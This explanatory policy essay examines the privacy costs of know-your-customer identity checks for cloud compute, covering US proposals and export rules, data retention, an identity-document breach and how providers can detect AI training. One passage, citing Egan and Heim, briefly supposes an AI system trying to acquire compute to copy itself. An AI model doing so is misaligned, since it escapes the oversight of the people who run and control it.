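# Privacy and civil-liberties costs of identity checks for cloud compute

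## What identity checks for cloud compute are and which rules exist

Identity-check rules for cloud compute require a company that rents out computing power to establish who its customers are, before or while serving them. The idea comes from "know your customer" (KYC) rules in banking. "Compute" means computing power, here mostly time on the specialised chips that train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models.

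Since 2021, two US presidents, the Commerce Department, several members of Congress and Microsoft have each proposed some form of identity check for cloud compute. Most of these proposals never became binding. The main one that did, in November 2026, works through export controls and checks companies more than individuals, so current law is narrower than a general requirement for cloud customers to show identification.

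### What renting compute involves

A customer can rent a server within minutes by opening an account on a provider's website, entering a payment card and picking a type of machine. This is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider supplies raw processing, storage or networking, and the customer installs the software it chooses. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) described a world market of roughly $180 billion, about two-thirds of it held by three US companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud. These companies also rent out clusters of thousands of AI chips, because few developers can afford to build and run their own data centre.

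Cloud providers already collect customers' names, addresses and whatever else they need to open an account as part of ordinary business. Allison and Triolo point out that providers can also see when somebody is using computing capacity on a large scale. Their usage figures are quite exact because they bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim (2023) note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that anyone can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations.

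A cloud provider can estimate from an invoice how much computation a customer has used. Suppose a customer runs 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common type for AI work, for thirty days, or 720,000 chip-hours. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part) per second at its peak. Training software gets perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so the month's total is roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.

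A cloud provider normally cares mainly that a customer's payment card works. Egan and Heim wrote that in 2023 US providers had no obligation to verify who a customer was before giving them access to advanced AI chips. An identity check requires the provider to compare the details a customer enters with an independent source, such as an identity document or a company register. The provider may also have to identify a company's beneficial owner, the individual who controls it. It must keep the results in case officials later ask for them, and under some schemes it must turn certain customers away or report them to the government without being asked.

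### Why governments want the names

The older purpose of identity checks, unrelated to AI, is to counter foreign hackers who rent American servers and attack from them. Traffic from such a server looks domestic, the rental may last only a day, and investigators who trace the traffic find an account under a false name. In January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to require US cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers.

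The order followed the discovery of the SolarWinds breach, in which operators linked to Russia got into US government networks. According to Allison and Triolo, the intruders did this partly by hijacking Microsoft's managed cloud services. Identity checks on people who open accounts don't stop someone who takes over another customer's existing service. They could help against attackers who rent servers, unless those attackers can get a convincing false identity.

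Identifying who trains powerful AI models became a purpose of identity checks for cloud compute in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. One concern behind the order was that Chinese companies could still rent the most advanced AI chips by the hour, although the US had barred the sale of those chips to them since October 2022. Officials also feared that a sufficiently capable model, whoever trained it, could help its owner write malicious code or, eventually, design a biological weapon.

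Egan and Heim make the fullest case for checks on AI customers. They argue that once a chip is sold abroad, the seller can't control where it goes or how it is used. A cloud provider can see how much computing each customer uses and can cut off access at any time. Rented access therefore allows finer control than a ban on sales. It also avoids driving foreign customers to Chinese suppliers, as Egan and Heim expect a blanket ban on cloud access would.

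Their case goes beyond China. Few developers can get enough compute to train a frontier model without a large provider, so providers are a natural place to monitor AI development. Monitoring them would give a government early warning of a sudden jump in a developer's capabilities and show it which firms to talk to about risks. The government could also check whether AI companies were keeping their voluntary safety promises. They add in a footnote that an AI system trying to acquire compute to copy itself would face an obstacle if a provider served only real legal entities.

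To keep the scheme narrow, the government would set a threshold in total computing operations high enough to cover only frontier developers, and would revise it as training methods improved. Nothing would change for customers below the threshold. For those above it, providers would collect information, check for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a government-defined "high-risk" profile. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme with industry and try to get allied countries to join.

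The authors see very little loss of privacy, at least from controls on Chinese customers. They argue that targeting the heaviest users "does not require privacy trade-offs" because providers already hold the usage figures. That seems right about the usage figures, but less obviously right about the verified name, which is new information, or the record that links the name to those figures.

A customer can stay below the threshold at every provider by splitting a large job among several. Egan and Heim anticipate this and propose that providers collaborate, with government guidance on how to share information without breaking antitrust law. This is a sensible response to evasion, but competitors would then share information about customers, including some who have not crossed the threshold at any provider.

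A larger difficulty is that the two purposes require checks of different scope. A compute threshold can catch frontier developers, who need thousands of chips and a large budget, but it will never catch a hacker who needs only one cheap server. The good arguments for checking a handful of giant customers therefore don't support checking everybody, and anyone who wants to trace hackers through identity checks has to defend that much broader measure separately.

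### The 2024 proposal and what became of it

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring every US provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to run a customer identification program, a written procedure for collecting, verifying and storing identifying information such as names, payment details and internet addresses. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained very large AI models. If the department found a threat, it could use "special measures" to make a provider close an account or refuse to open one. The duties would also apply to resellers, which repackage the big companies' servers.

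The identification program applied whether or not a customer trained advanced models, and in practice it reached beyond foreigners because a provider cannot tell who is foreign until it has asked everyone. Allison and Triolo wrote at the time that US officials could defend the rules as narrow, at first affecting only a few foreign companies rich enough to train the most advanced models, but that defence fits only the training reports.

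Allison and Triolo also pointed out a legal weakness in both executive orders, which relied on a 1970s emergency-powers statute that also supports US sanctions. Some legal scholars thought presidents were already stretching that statute. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans raised privacy and trade-secret concerns.

The department aimed to issue a final rule before the end of 2024 but did not. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction behind the training reports. He left in place his own 2021 order, which is the basis for the identity checks. The department does not appear to have finalised the proposal since, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still calling for a mandate of this kind in December 2026. It is unclear whether officials have formally withdrawn the proposal or left it pending,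 but cloud companies do not have to follow it in either case.

Customer checks returned through export controls. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, changed how the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, reviews licence applications for advanced chips. One condition for shipping certain chips to China is that the recipient use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access to them. This puts the duty on whoever receives the hardware, and ten months later the Bureau based a much larger rule on the same approach.

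### The 2026 export rule

The Bureau had helped create the gap it set out to close. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and it repeated this view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully rent one in a third country.

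The Bureau announced the new rule in mid-November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is its term for what most people call AI). According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Its stated aim is to stop companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments by using remote access in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November as an "interim final" rule, which means it binds at once and the public comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027.

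The most detailed public account of the rule is *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The new control applies to the hardware, not the rental contract. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it is for a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to or for certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Macau and the embargoed countries number more than twenty and include China.

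A manufacturer in Taiwan needs a licence to sell servers to a Norwegian operator if it knows that the operator plans to rent most of them to a Singapore company owned by a Chinese group. Morrison Foerster explain that the control also applies if the operator first meant to serve Norwegian hospitals and signs the Singapore company a year later, whether or not the person holding the chips took part in the original sale. Export law often disregards a small share of US content in a foreign product, but the Bureau has removed that allowance here, so putting the chips in a foreign-made machine does not avoid the control.

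Total processing performance (TPP) is a speed rating for chips that the Bureau introduced when it tightened its controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 989 × 16, or 15,800. The score is the same for 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. Reaching the threshold of 12,000,000 therefore takes about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's later B200s, which are rated at around 36,000 each.

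That is a lot of hardware for a person but not much for an AI company. At two dollars per chip-hour, 760 chips cost a little over a million dollars a month. Executive Order 14110 had set its provisional threshold for worrying models at 10²⁶ operations, and 760 H100s running at 40 percent efficiency would take more than ten years to reach that total. The comparison is imperfect because TPP measures capacity, while the order's threshold measured work done. Still, the export rule clearly covers much smaller customers than the frontier ones Egan and Heim had in mind, though only companies with ties to the listed countries.

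An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings, because the Bureau adds up capacity across "linked data centres", facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves the listed countries' companies from the rest. It is less clear whether capacity is also added up across customers. Morrison Foerster refers to capacity provided to "companies", while Wiley's summary says "an entity". If all customers from the listed countries are counted together, fifty small Chinese tenants could put a data centre over the threshold, and its operator would need to know about each of them. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the way capacity is added up as issues industry should comment on.

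A data centre that was already providing this much compute to covered companies before the rule was published must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". The sanction applies to future shipments because the operator already has its current chips. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show, are exempt, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Shipments already in transit when the rule was published have a separate 30-day grace period, with conditions.

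The same document requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that they will be diverted to China. Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The document also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

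The control applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia has gone through none of these, so the rule does not seem to cover a Chinese customer who rents that chip.

### Checking a parent company and checking a passport

The pressure to check customers comes from the word "knowledge" in the rule, though the accounts of the rule don't suggest that every customer must fill in a form. Under US export law, a person "knows" something if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials may infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. A chip seller who avoids asking about a data centre's tenants is therefore no safer than one who asks and finds a problem. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the Bureau's resulting requirement that data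 centres, foreign chip factories and exporters perform "robust due diligence on their customers", covering "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from the listed countries.

In practice, an operator has to find out where a customer has its headquarters and who owns it, through every layer of ownership. It has to add up how much capacity the customer and others like it can use across all linked sites. It also has to notice changes, because the rules treat a Dutch start-up differently once a Chinese group buys it. An operator that then applies for a licence will have to tell the Bureau whom it serves.

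Most of this is information about companies. Much of it is in company registers, annual reports and commercial databases, and a good part is public. A passport check instead collects a named individual's date of birth, nationality, photograph and document number in a file that a thief can use. The two checks can also give different results. The headquarters test does not flag a Chinese citizen employed by a Dutch firm with a Dutch parent, so the provider has no need to see her identity documents. The rule does cover a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, even if all its staff were born in Singapore.

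The export rule probably has little effect on personal privacy when the customer is a large listed company. But its wording on due diligence is wider than its licence test. Tracing "ownership or control" can lead to individuals, and in a privately held company it usually does. If the chain of owners ends in four shareholders, the operator needs their names and some evidence of where they live, so a check on the parent company becomes a check on people. An operator unsure how much diligence counts as "robust" has a strong incentive to collect more than it needs, because the penalties are all for knowing too little.

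### Proposals to go further

Two recent proposals concern the servers inside the United States that the export rule seems not to cover. On 26 June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). Federal law generally forbids providers from voluntarily giving customers' content or records to the government, and the sponsors argue that a company that finds a foreign adversary using its servers should not face legal risk for reporting it.

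The sponsors describe their bill somewhat differently. Gottheimer presents it as legal clarity for companies that want to report. In the same release, Moolenaar describes legislation that "will require" providers to protect national security by verifying their users' identities. According to the release's summary, the bill permits reports but does not require providers to verify anyone. If it has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

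Microsoft would go much further. On 8 December 2026 its president, Brad Smith, repeated a call he first made in 2023 for the government to require the major US cloud providers to screen customers who develop AI on their infrastructure and to report potentially questionable behaviour (*Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers*, The News International, 2026). The proposal is part of a wider package that includes legal limits on dangerous AI capabilities (*Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

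Smith was particularly concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Presumably, he reasoned that the maker of a closed model can monitor its users and cut them off, while only the company renting out the chips can do this for an open model. That reasoning is fair, but Microsoft is one of the three companies that rent out most of these chips. A mandate would also bind its competitors, and a company of Microsoft's size can bear the cost of compliance more easily than a small provider can.

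The public reports don't make clear which customers the proposal would cover. Smith is targeting harmful development by America's rivals, but the duty as reported covers customers who develop AI software, and the reports don't mention a compute threshold or nationality. That description includes a graduate student who adapts an open model on a single rented chip.

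## What customers must hand over and how long it is kept

The Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, is the most detailed American plan for what a cloud customer would have to hand over. Its section on customer identification programs, § 7.302, lists each field that a general identity check would collect. Providers don't have to follow the proposal, but the public reports of Microsoft's proposal contain no comparable list.

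### Proving that the rule does not apply

Section 7.302 first requires a provider to have procedures for determining whether a potential customer, and every beneficial owner of that customer, is a "US person". If any of them is not, the provider must collect the listed details, verify them and keep records. Otherwise, the rest of the rule does not apply to the account.

Providers must determine whether each customer is a US person, and they can't rely on the customer's word, because a hacker abroad with a stolen card could enter a Chicago address to avoid the checks. The proposal therefore requires providers to "exercise reasonable due diligence" to find out the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person. Even a developer who does live in Chicago has to show that she qualifies for the exemption before she can benefit from it.

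The proposal is inconsistent about how much American customers have to show. In the explanatory preamble, the department says that providers would collect basic details from all prospective customers but verify only the foreign ones. The regulation itself exempts an account if the provider "verifies", by documents or other means, that the customer and all owners are US persons. Courts normally give the text of a regulation more weight than its preamble, and under that text Americans would be checked too, though without the record-keeping required for foreigners.

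The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centres and other mostly small and medium-sized companies, argued that a provider can be confident someone is not foreign only if it verifies everybody. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include major cloud providers, said the same. The emergency-powers statute behind the proposal covers transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so both groups also argued that the department can't use it to make a Texas company collect data about a Texas customer. These groups have an obvious interest in avoiding compliance costs, but their conclusion that sorting foreign customers from domestic ones means verifying everyone seems to me hard to dispute.

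The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, considered how the check would affect individual Americans. CDT (2024) noted that very few of the documents US employers must examine before hiring someone prove citizenship or permanent residence. A US passport and a green card do, and a birth certificate possibly does, but a driving licence doesn't because foreign visitors can get one. CDT concluded that the proposal "encourages or effectively requires" providers to demand proof of citizenship or permanent residence. It also expected many providers to keep copies, because they would have to show an auditor that they had authenticated the documents and would face penalties if they couldn't. CDT said this could expose people such as journalists, dissidents and business people who often travel abroad.

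CDT's argument relies on a summary of "US person" that is narrower than the proposal's definition. CDT wrote that the term generally means a citizen or lawful permanent resident, but the proposal also includes organisations formed under US law and "any person located in the United States". A Brazilian student in Ohio on a visa is therefore a US person under the proposal. This removes CDT's reason for ruling out driving licences, because the holder's nationality doesn't matter if the holder is in the country. A provider could instead try to establish location from an Ohio licence, a US billing address and a connection from an Ohio network, without asking for a passport.

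Evidence of location is weak, however. CCIA pointed out that attackers can disguise where they connect from, and a licence shows only where somebody lived when a state issued it. An American journalist who opens an account from Istanbul, a case close to one of CDT's own examples, is outside the United States, so she has to rely on her citizenship, and a passport is the obvious proof. Under the wider definition, CDT's argument therefore applies only to Americans abroad and anyone whose provider doesn't trust the evidence of location, rather than to Americans in general. The second group could be large. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected providers to err on the side of caution because they would face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, with no guidance on what proof is enough.

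The definition also leaves open when a customer's location counts, a problem CDT did not raise. If the Brazilian student flies home for the summer and logs in from São Paulo, she may have become a foreign customer. A provider that took this seriously would have to keep tracking where its exempt customers log in from.

Section 7.302 does not require a provider to keep a copy of an American's passport, so CDT's prediction about retained copies is about incentives. The record-keeping duty covers only foreign customers and foreign owners, and even for them a written description of the document is enough. A provider could note that it had checked a US passport on a certain date and then delete the image. But the department could request an audit of the provider's program, and nothing in the text guarantees that a note would satisfy the auditor. The department asked for comments on whether to require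 secure deletion of data from purely American accounts. CDT wanted the final rule to require prompt destruction once a customer had proved their status.

### The details a foreign customer must give

Suppose a programmer in Nairobi wants to rent a small server for ten dollars a month. Before the provider opens the account, it must obtain:

- her full legal name;
- her home or business street address, and the location or locations from which she will use the service;
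- her means and source of payment, which can include a card number, an account number, customer and transaction identifiers, or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet;
- her email address and telephone number;
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access or administrative action.

An IP address is the number that identifies a connection to the internet. It usually reveals the user's approximate location, and often the network they are on, such as a university, an employer or a hotel. A single address reveals little, but a dated list of every login can show when a person works, travels and changes jobs.

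The clause on IP addresses is unclear. It is in a list of things to obtain before the account opens, when there are no logins to record. It also ties the log to "ongoing verification" of the foreign person's control of the account, so a provider could argue that it only has to keep the logins it uses for that purpose. CDT read the clause as covering every access, which is the more natural reading and the one a provider worried about penalties would probably adopt.

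The department left national identification numbers off its list of required information because it judged that checking them would be unduly burdensome and wasn't necessary to verify identity. The list also omits date of birth and nationality. But a passport contains all of these, along with a photograph, so a provider that verifies the programmer by passport and keeps a copy holds data that the department decided not to require.

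The list applies regardless of spending or computing power, whether a customer rents a ten-dollar server or a thousand AI chips. The definition of the service also includes "complimentary or 'trial' offerings". A provider can tailor its procedures to the risk of its products, but it must collect at least the listed details.

### The owners behind a company

When the customer is a company, the provider must identify its beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or holds at least 25 percent of it. At most four people can each hold 25 percent, but any number might have substantial control. The department invited comments on that phrase.

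Each foreign beneficial owner has to supply the same details as a customer. If an investor in Seoul owns 30 percent of a software firm, the provider must obtain her home address, her telephone number and, on a literal reading, her payment details and IP addresses, even if she has never used the firm's servers. The duty can also apply to American companies. A Delaware start-up loses the exemption if one founder lives in Toronto, holds a quarter of the shares and is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Customers would have to tell the provider when they added an owner, and the provider would have to recheck its information periodically.

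According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, service providers rarely if ever ask about beneficial owners today. Ownership of private companies is often confidential. Even for listed companies, the coalition said, public records show only direct shareholders, while the proposal covers anyone who "controls" a 25 percent stake, which extends at least one layer of ownership further up. So a large share of the new personal data would concern people who do not use the cloud.

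### How the provider checks the details

The provider must then verify the foreign customer and the owners before it opens the account. It may use documents, other methods or both, as long as it can form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who they are. If it uses documents, its written program must specify which ones it accepts and how it checks that they are valid. The program only has to describe any other methods, such as comparing a name and address with a commercial database. The department asked whether it should require particular checks, such as confirming an email address or a payment, and whether digital identification should count.

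This flexibility could protect privacy, since a low-risk provider might never need to see a passport, but it could equally harm it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the proposal describes the factors in a risk assessment but not the steps required at each level of risk. In its view, only extensive document checks on every potential customer would be clearly safe for the provider. A provider that doubted a business customer's identity would also have to make further inquiries about individuals, including the people who sign for the account. A customer who fails the check may face restricted use, extra monitoring or refusal.

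The number of people who would be checked is very uncertain. The department assumed that each check would take an employee twenty minutes and cost $39. Its low estimate was 2,000 checks a year, based on 20 firms with 100 new accounts each, and its high estimate was about 1.8 million, based on 1,837 firms with 1,000 accounts each. The coalition thought even the high estimate was far too small, because web hosting might count as infrastructure and there are nearly 200 million active websites. Neither of the department's estimates seems to include the Americans whom providers would have to check in order to exempt them.

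### How long two years can be

For every foreign customer and owner, the provider must keep all the identifying information it obtained, a copy or description of any document it relied on, a record of any other checks and their results, and an explanation of how it resolved any significant discrepancy. It must keep these records for at least two years after the account is closed or last accessed.

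The two-year retention period begins only when the account ends. Suppose the programmer in Nairobi opens her account on 1 March 2027 and closes it on 1 March 2033. The provider must keep her records, including the login from her first day, until 1 March 2035, eight years after she opened the account. If she logs in once each working day, the log will contain about 1,500 dated entries. Automated tools that manage a server can add many more.

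Every login also extends the retention period for the whole file. If a customer signs in once a year to check on an old website, the provider must keep her original identity records indefinitely. The text doesn't specify which date counts if an account goes unused for years before anyone closes it. The two-year period is a minimum, and there is no maximum, so a cautious provider can keep everything longer.

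The department justifies the rule by saying that investigators often start late. A victim may discover an intrusion a year after the hacker closed the account, and if the provider has already deleted the customer's details, investigators cannot trace the hacker any further. This is a good reason to keep some records after an account closes, but a weaker one for keeping a six-year-old login from a customer whom nobody suspects. The department did not explain why the retention period should run from the end of the account instead of from each login.

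CDT called the retention requirement disproportionate because it applies to all foreign customers, whatever the risk. It asked for a smaller set of data and a shorter retention period. It also saw a conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use. The department had already said that the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption. But names and login records are personal data under the GDPR, and the law's allowance for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member-state law. A provider with European customers would need another justification for keeping the data.

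### What clouds already hold and what the rule would add

The department believed that many providers already collected most of the listed information. Companies that commented on an earlier version said that practices varied, but that providers normally required an email address and a means of payment. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition similarly said that current systems collect, at most, what a company needs to take payments and send invoices. The table separates this ordinary business data from what the proposal would add for foreign customers.

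| Information | What a provider typically has today | What the proposal would add |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Whatever the customer typed in | Full legal name, verified |
| Address | Often a billing address | A street address and every place of use |
| Payment | Details needed to charge the customer | A duty to keep them for two years after the account ends |
| Contact details | Email, sometimes a telephone number | Both, in every case |
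| Logins | Security logs, kept as long as the provider chooses | IP address, date and time of each access, kept for two years after the account ends |
| Beneficial owners | Rarely anything | Names and personal details of foreign owners |
| Proof of identity | Usually none | A copy or description of a document, or the results of another check |

Much of the list is familiar, and supporters are right that a cloud customer who pays by card is already not anonymous to the provider. The largest additions are proof of identity and information about owners. These also make the other records more useful to a thief or an investigator, because a login log attached to a verified name and home address is a reliable history of one person, while a log under a made-up name is of limited use.

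The proposal also covers resellers, which often have the only relationship with the end customer, so the owner of the hardware may not know who that customer is. Many separate companies would therefore hold the data, including some small firms with little experience of protecting identity documents. The coalition reported one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program.

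### The risk of theft

CDT warned that such stores would make cloud providers attractive targets for the kind of attack the proposal aims to prevent. A 2026 breach at IDScan, a Louisiana company, shows how much data a breach can expose. IDScan checks identity documents for car-rental firms, entertainment venues, cannabis shops, gun shops and banks. When a client scans a visitor's card, IDScan stores the scan in its cloud to help verify later scans.

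In early September 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a dark-web marketplace was selling access to more than 153 million scans of US and Canadian driving licences. The database also held 10 million identification cards, more than three million travel documents and at least 579,000 medical cards, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026). Krebs confirmed the data was real by finding his own record in it.

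IDScan gave a much lower figure, telling the Illinois attorney general that 13 to 15 million people were affected, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). The stolen data may have included full names along with dates of birth and licence or passport numbers. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) also compares a figure of 13 million people with the marketplace's 153 million records. Both numbers could be right, since the marketplace counted scans and a regular visitor may have many, but only if people had ten or more scans each on average. IDScan did not explain its estimate, and it had not seen the complete set of stolen data.

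The intruders had access for at least five months, from 1 April to 2 September, and IDScan learned of the breach from outsiders, including the FBI. The company did not state a cause, but said it had restricted access to its application programming interfaces (APIs), which clients' software uses to exchange data with IDScan's systems, and had shut some of them down. Whittaker saw these changes as a possible clue to how the hackers got so much data.

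Under the 2024 proposal, a cloud provider could keep a description of each identity document instead of an image, so it would not have to build a store like IDScan's. McConvey (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*, expected the breach to renew debate about whether companies should keep raw images. The harm from such a breach is harder to undo than the loss of payment data, because nobody can replace a date of birth or a face the way a bank can replace a stolen card number within days.

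Stolen documents could also weaken the identity checks. CCIA argued that attackers would use stolen identities to get past them, and cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which warned that the market in identity fraud would grow to meet the demand. Attackers could get those identities from a marketplace with millions of genuine licence scans. A provider can ask for a live photograph to compare with the document. This catches some impostors, but the provider then also collects data about the customer's face.

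To address the risk of theft, the department's proposal required providers to prevent access by outsiders and by employees without a "need-to-know", using "encryption and/or other methods". These are sensible precautions, and many companies that hold identity documents are not subject to a comparable rule. They would help most against a stolen disk or a curious employee. Encryption protects less against an intruder who gets in through a legitimate client's account, because the system decrypts data for any authorised account. The "and/or" also makes encryption optional. The limit on sharing is looser still, since it allows any "lawful" access by third parties.

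### Outside verification companies

Most cloud providers would probably hire a verification company to check passports. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that providers' sign-up systems were not built to collect identity documents or compare them with live images, so they would have to connect those systems to an outside service. The verification company would then hold the documents, and the provider would need to receive only the result.

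Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, introduced a check of this kind in 2026. The check controls access to a model that Anthropic operates, not to a rented machine on which customers can install software, so it falls outside the 2024 proposal. It still shows how a technology company and an outside verifier can divide the work.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that a user must present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans or mobile driving licences. The verifier, Persona, collects and holds the document and the selfie. Anthropic does not store copies on its own systems, but it can view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the records, but the help page does not give the period. The data is encrypted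 in transit and in storage, and Anthropic says it shares the data with nobody else except in response to valid legal process.

SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that the policy, due to take effect on 8 July, also covered a facial geometry template, a set of measurements derived from the face. A company spokesperson said the check applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Anthropic's help page lists broader uses, including access to certain capabilities and routine "platform integrity checks".

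Under this arrangement, Anthropic knows what a customer does with the service but doesn't keep her passport on its own servers, so a thief who breaks into them won't find it. The separation is only partial, because Anthropic can still open the record. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention, which goes somewhat beyond confirming one user's identity.

If many cloud providers hired the same verifier, a single breach could expose customers of all of them, as the IDScan breach exposed people who had visited unrelated businesses. Section 7.302 sets no separate security standard for verifiers. A provider would have to describe the verification services it uses when it certifies its program to the department each year, but it would remain responsible for protecting the records.

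## What providers can see of a training run and what they would report

A cloud company that has checked a customer's passport knows who she is, but not what she does with the machines she rents. The AI part of the 2024 proposal would require the company to detect when a foreign customer trains a large model and report it to the Commerce Department. How intrusive this is depends on what the company can learn without opening the customer's files and how often it would guess wrong.

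### What the bill and the machines reveal

Egan and Heim based their 2023 scheme on billing records, which show how much computing a customer uses but not the customer's code or data. They proposed warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the compute threshold, so that the provider could finish its identity check before the customer crossed it.

A longer study by Heim and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), looked at what else providers can observe. It drew on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on six interviews with them.

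| Information | Do providers already collect it? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer is, though customers can fake much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer can have done; very hard to fake |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the service running | Whether machines are working on one job, and perhaps what kind |
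| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Finer clues to the kind and amount of computation |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | What the model is and what it learns from |

Traffic and power are informative because developers train large models in repeated steps across thousands of chips. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, should change. The chips then exchange their results before the next step begins. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about one second, with power high during the calculation and lower during the exchange.

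Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, has no such common rhythm. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, while the load from inference varies unpredictably. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3 percent of power capacity to spare, against about 21 percent for inference, because chips working on the same training run reach peak power at the same time.

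The total computation on a customer's bill is only an upper limit on the size of any one training run. A customer who rents 32,000 H100 chips for three months could train one model with 10²⁶ operations or ten models with a tenth of that each. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use, including experiments and failed attempts, may be two to four times what the final training run takes. A customer can also reach a high total without training anything. A company that uses 5,000 H100s to answer users' questions, at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, would pass 10²⁶ operations in about nineteen months. A threshold based on a running total therefore needs a time limit, or every large, steady customer will eventually exceed it.

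None of these measurements shows what a model can do. A provider can't tell from power use whether a model will translate poetry or look for weaknesses in software. The provider can ask the customer, but Egan and Heim concede that the answer is hard to verify.

Measurements that contain no customer data can still reveal confidential information. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns in a footnote that some readings from inside a machine could expose details of the customer's data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, list earlier experiments that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and parameters. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from how a model divided work among its parts. These were deliberate attacks, often using much finer measurements than a cloud company needs for billing. A monthly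 total of chip-hours poses little risk of this kind, but the risk grows as monitoring becomes more detailed.

### Telling training from other work

To judge whether a customer is training a model, a provider can start with the order. A customer who orders tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network is probably planning a large training run. For less obvious cases, researchers have built classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort jobs into types.

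In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy on AI jobs from a computing centre at MIT. They doubted that this accuracy would carry over to a commercial cloud, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so the jobs were more uniform than those of real customers. They also thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

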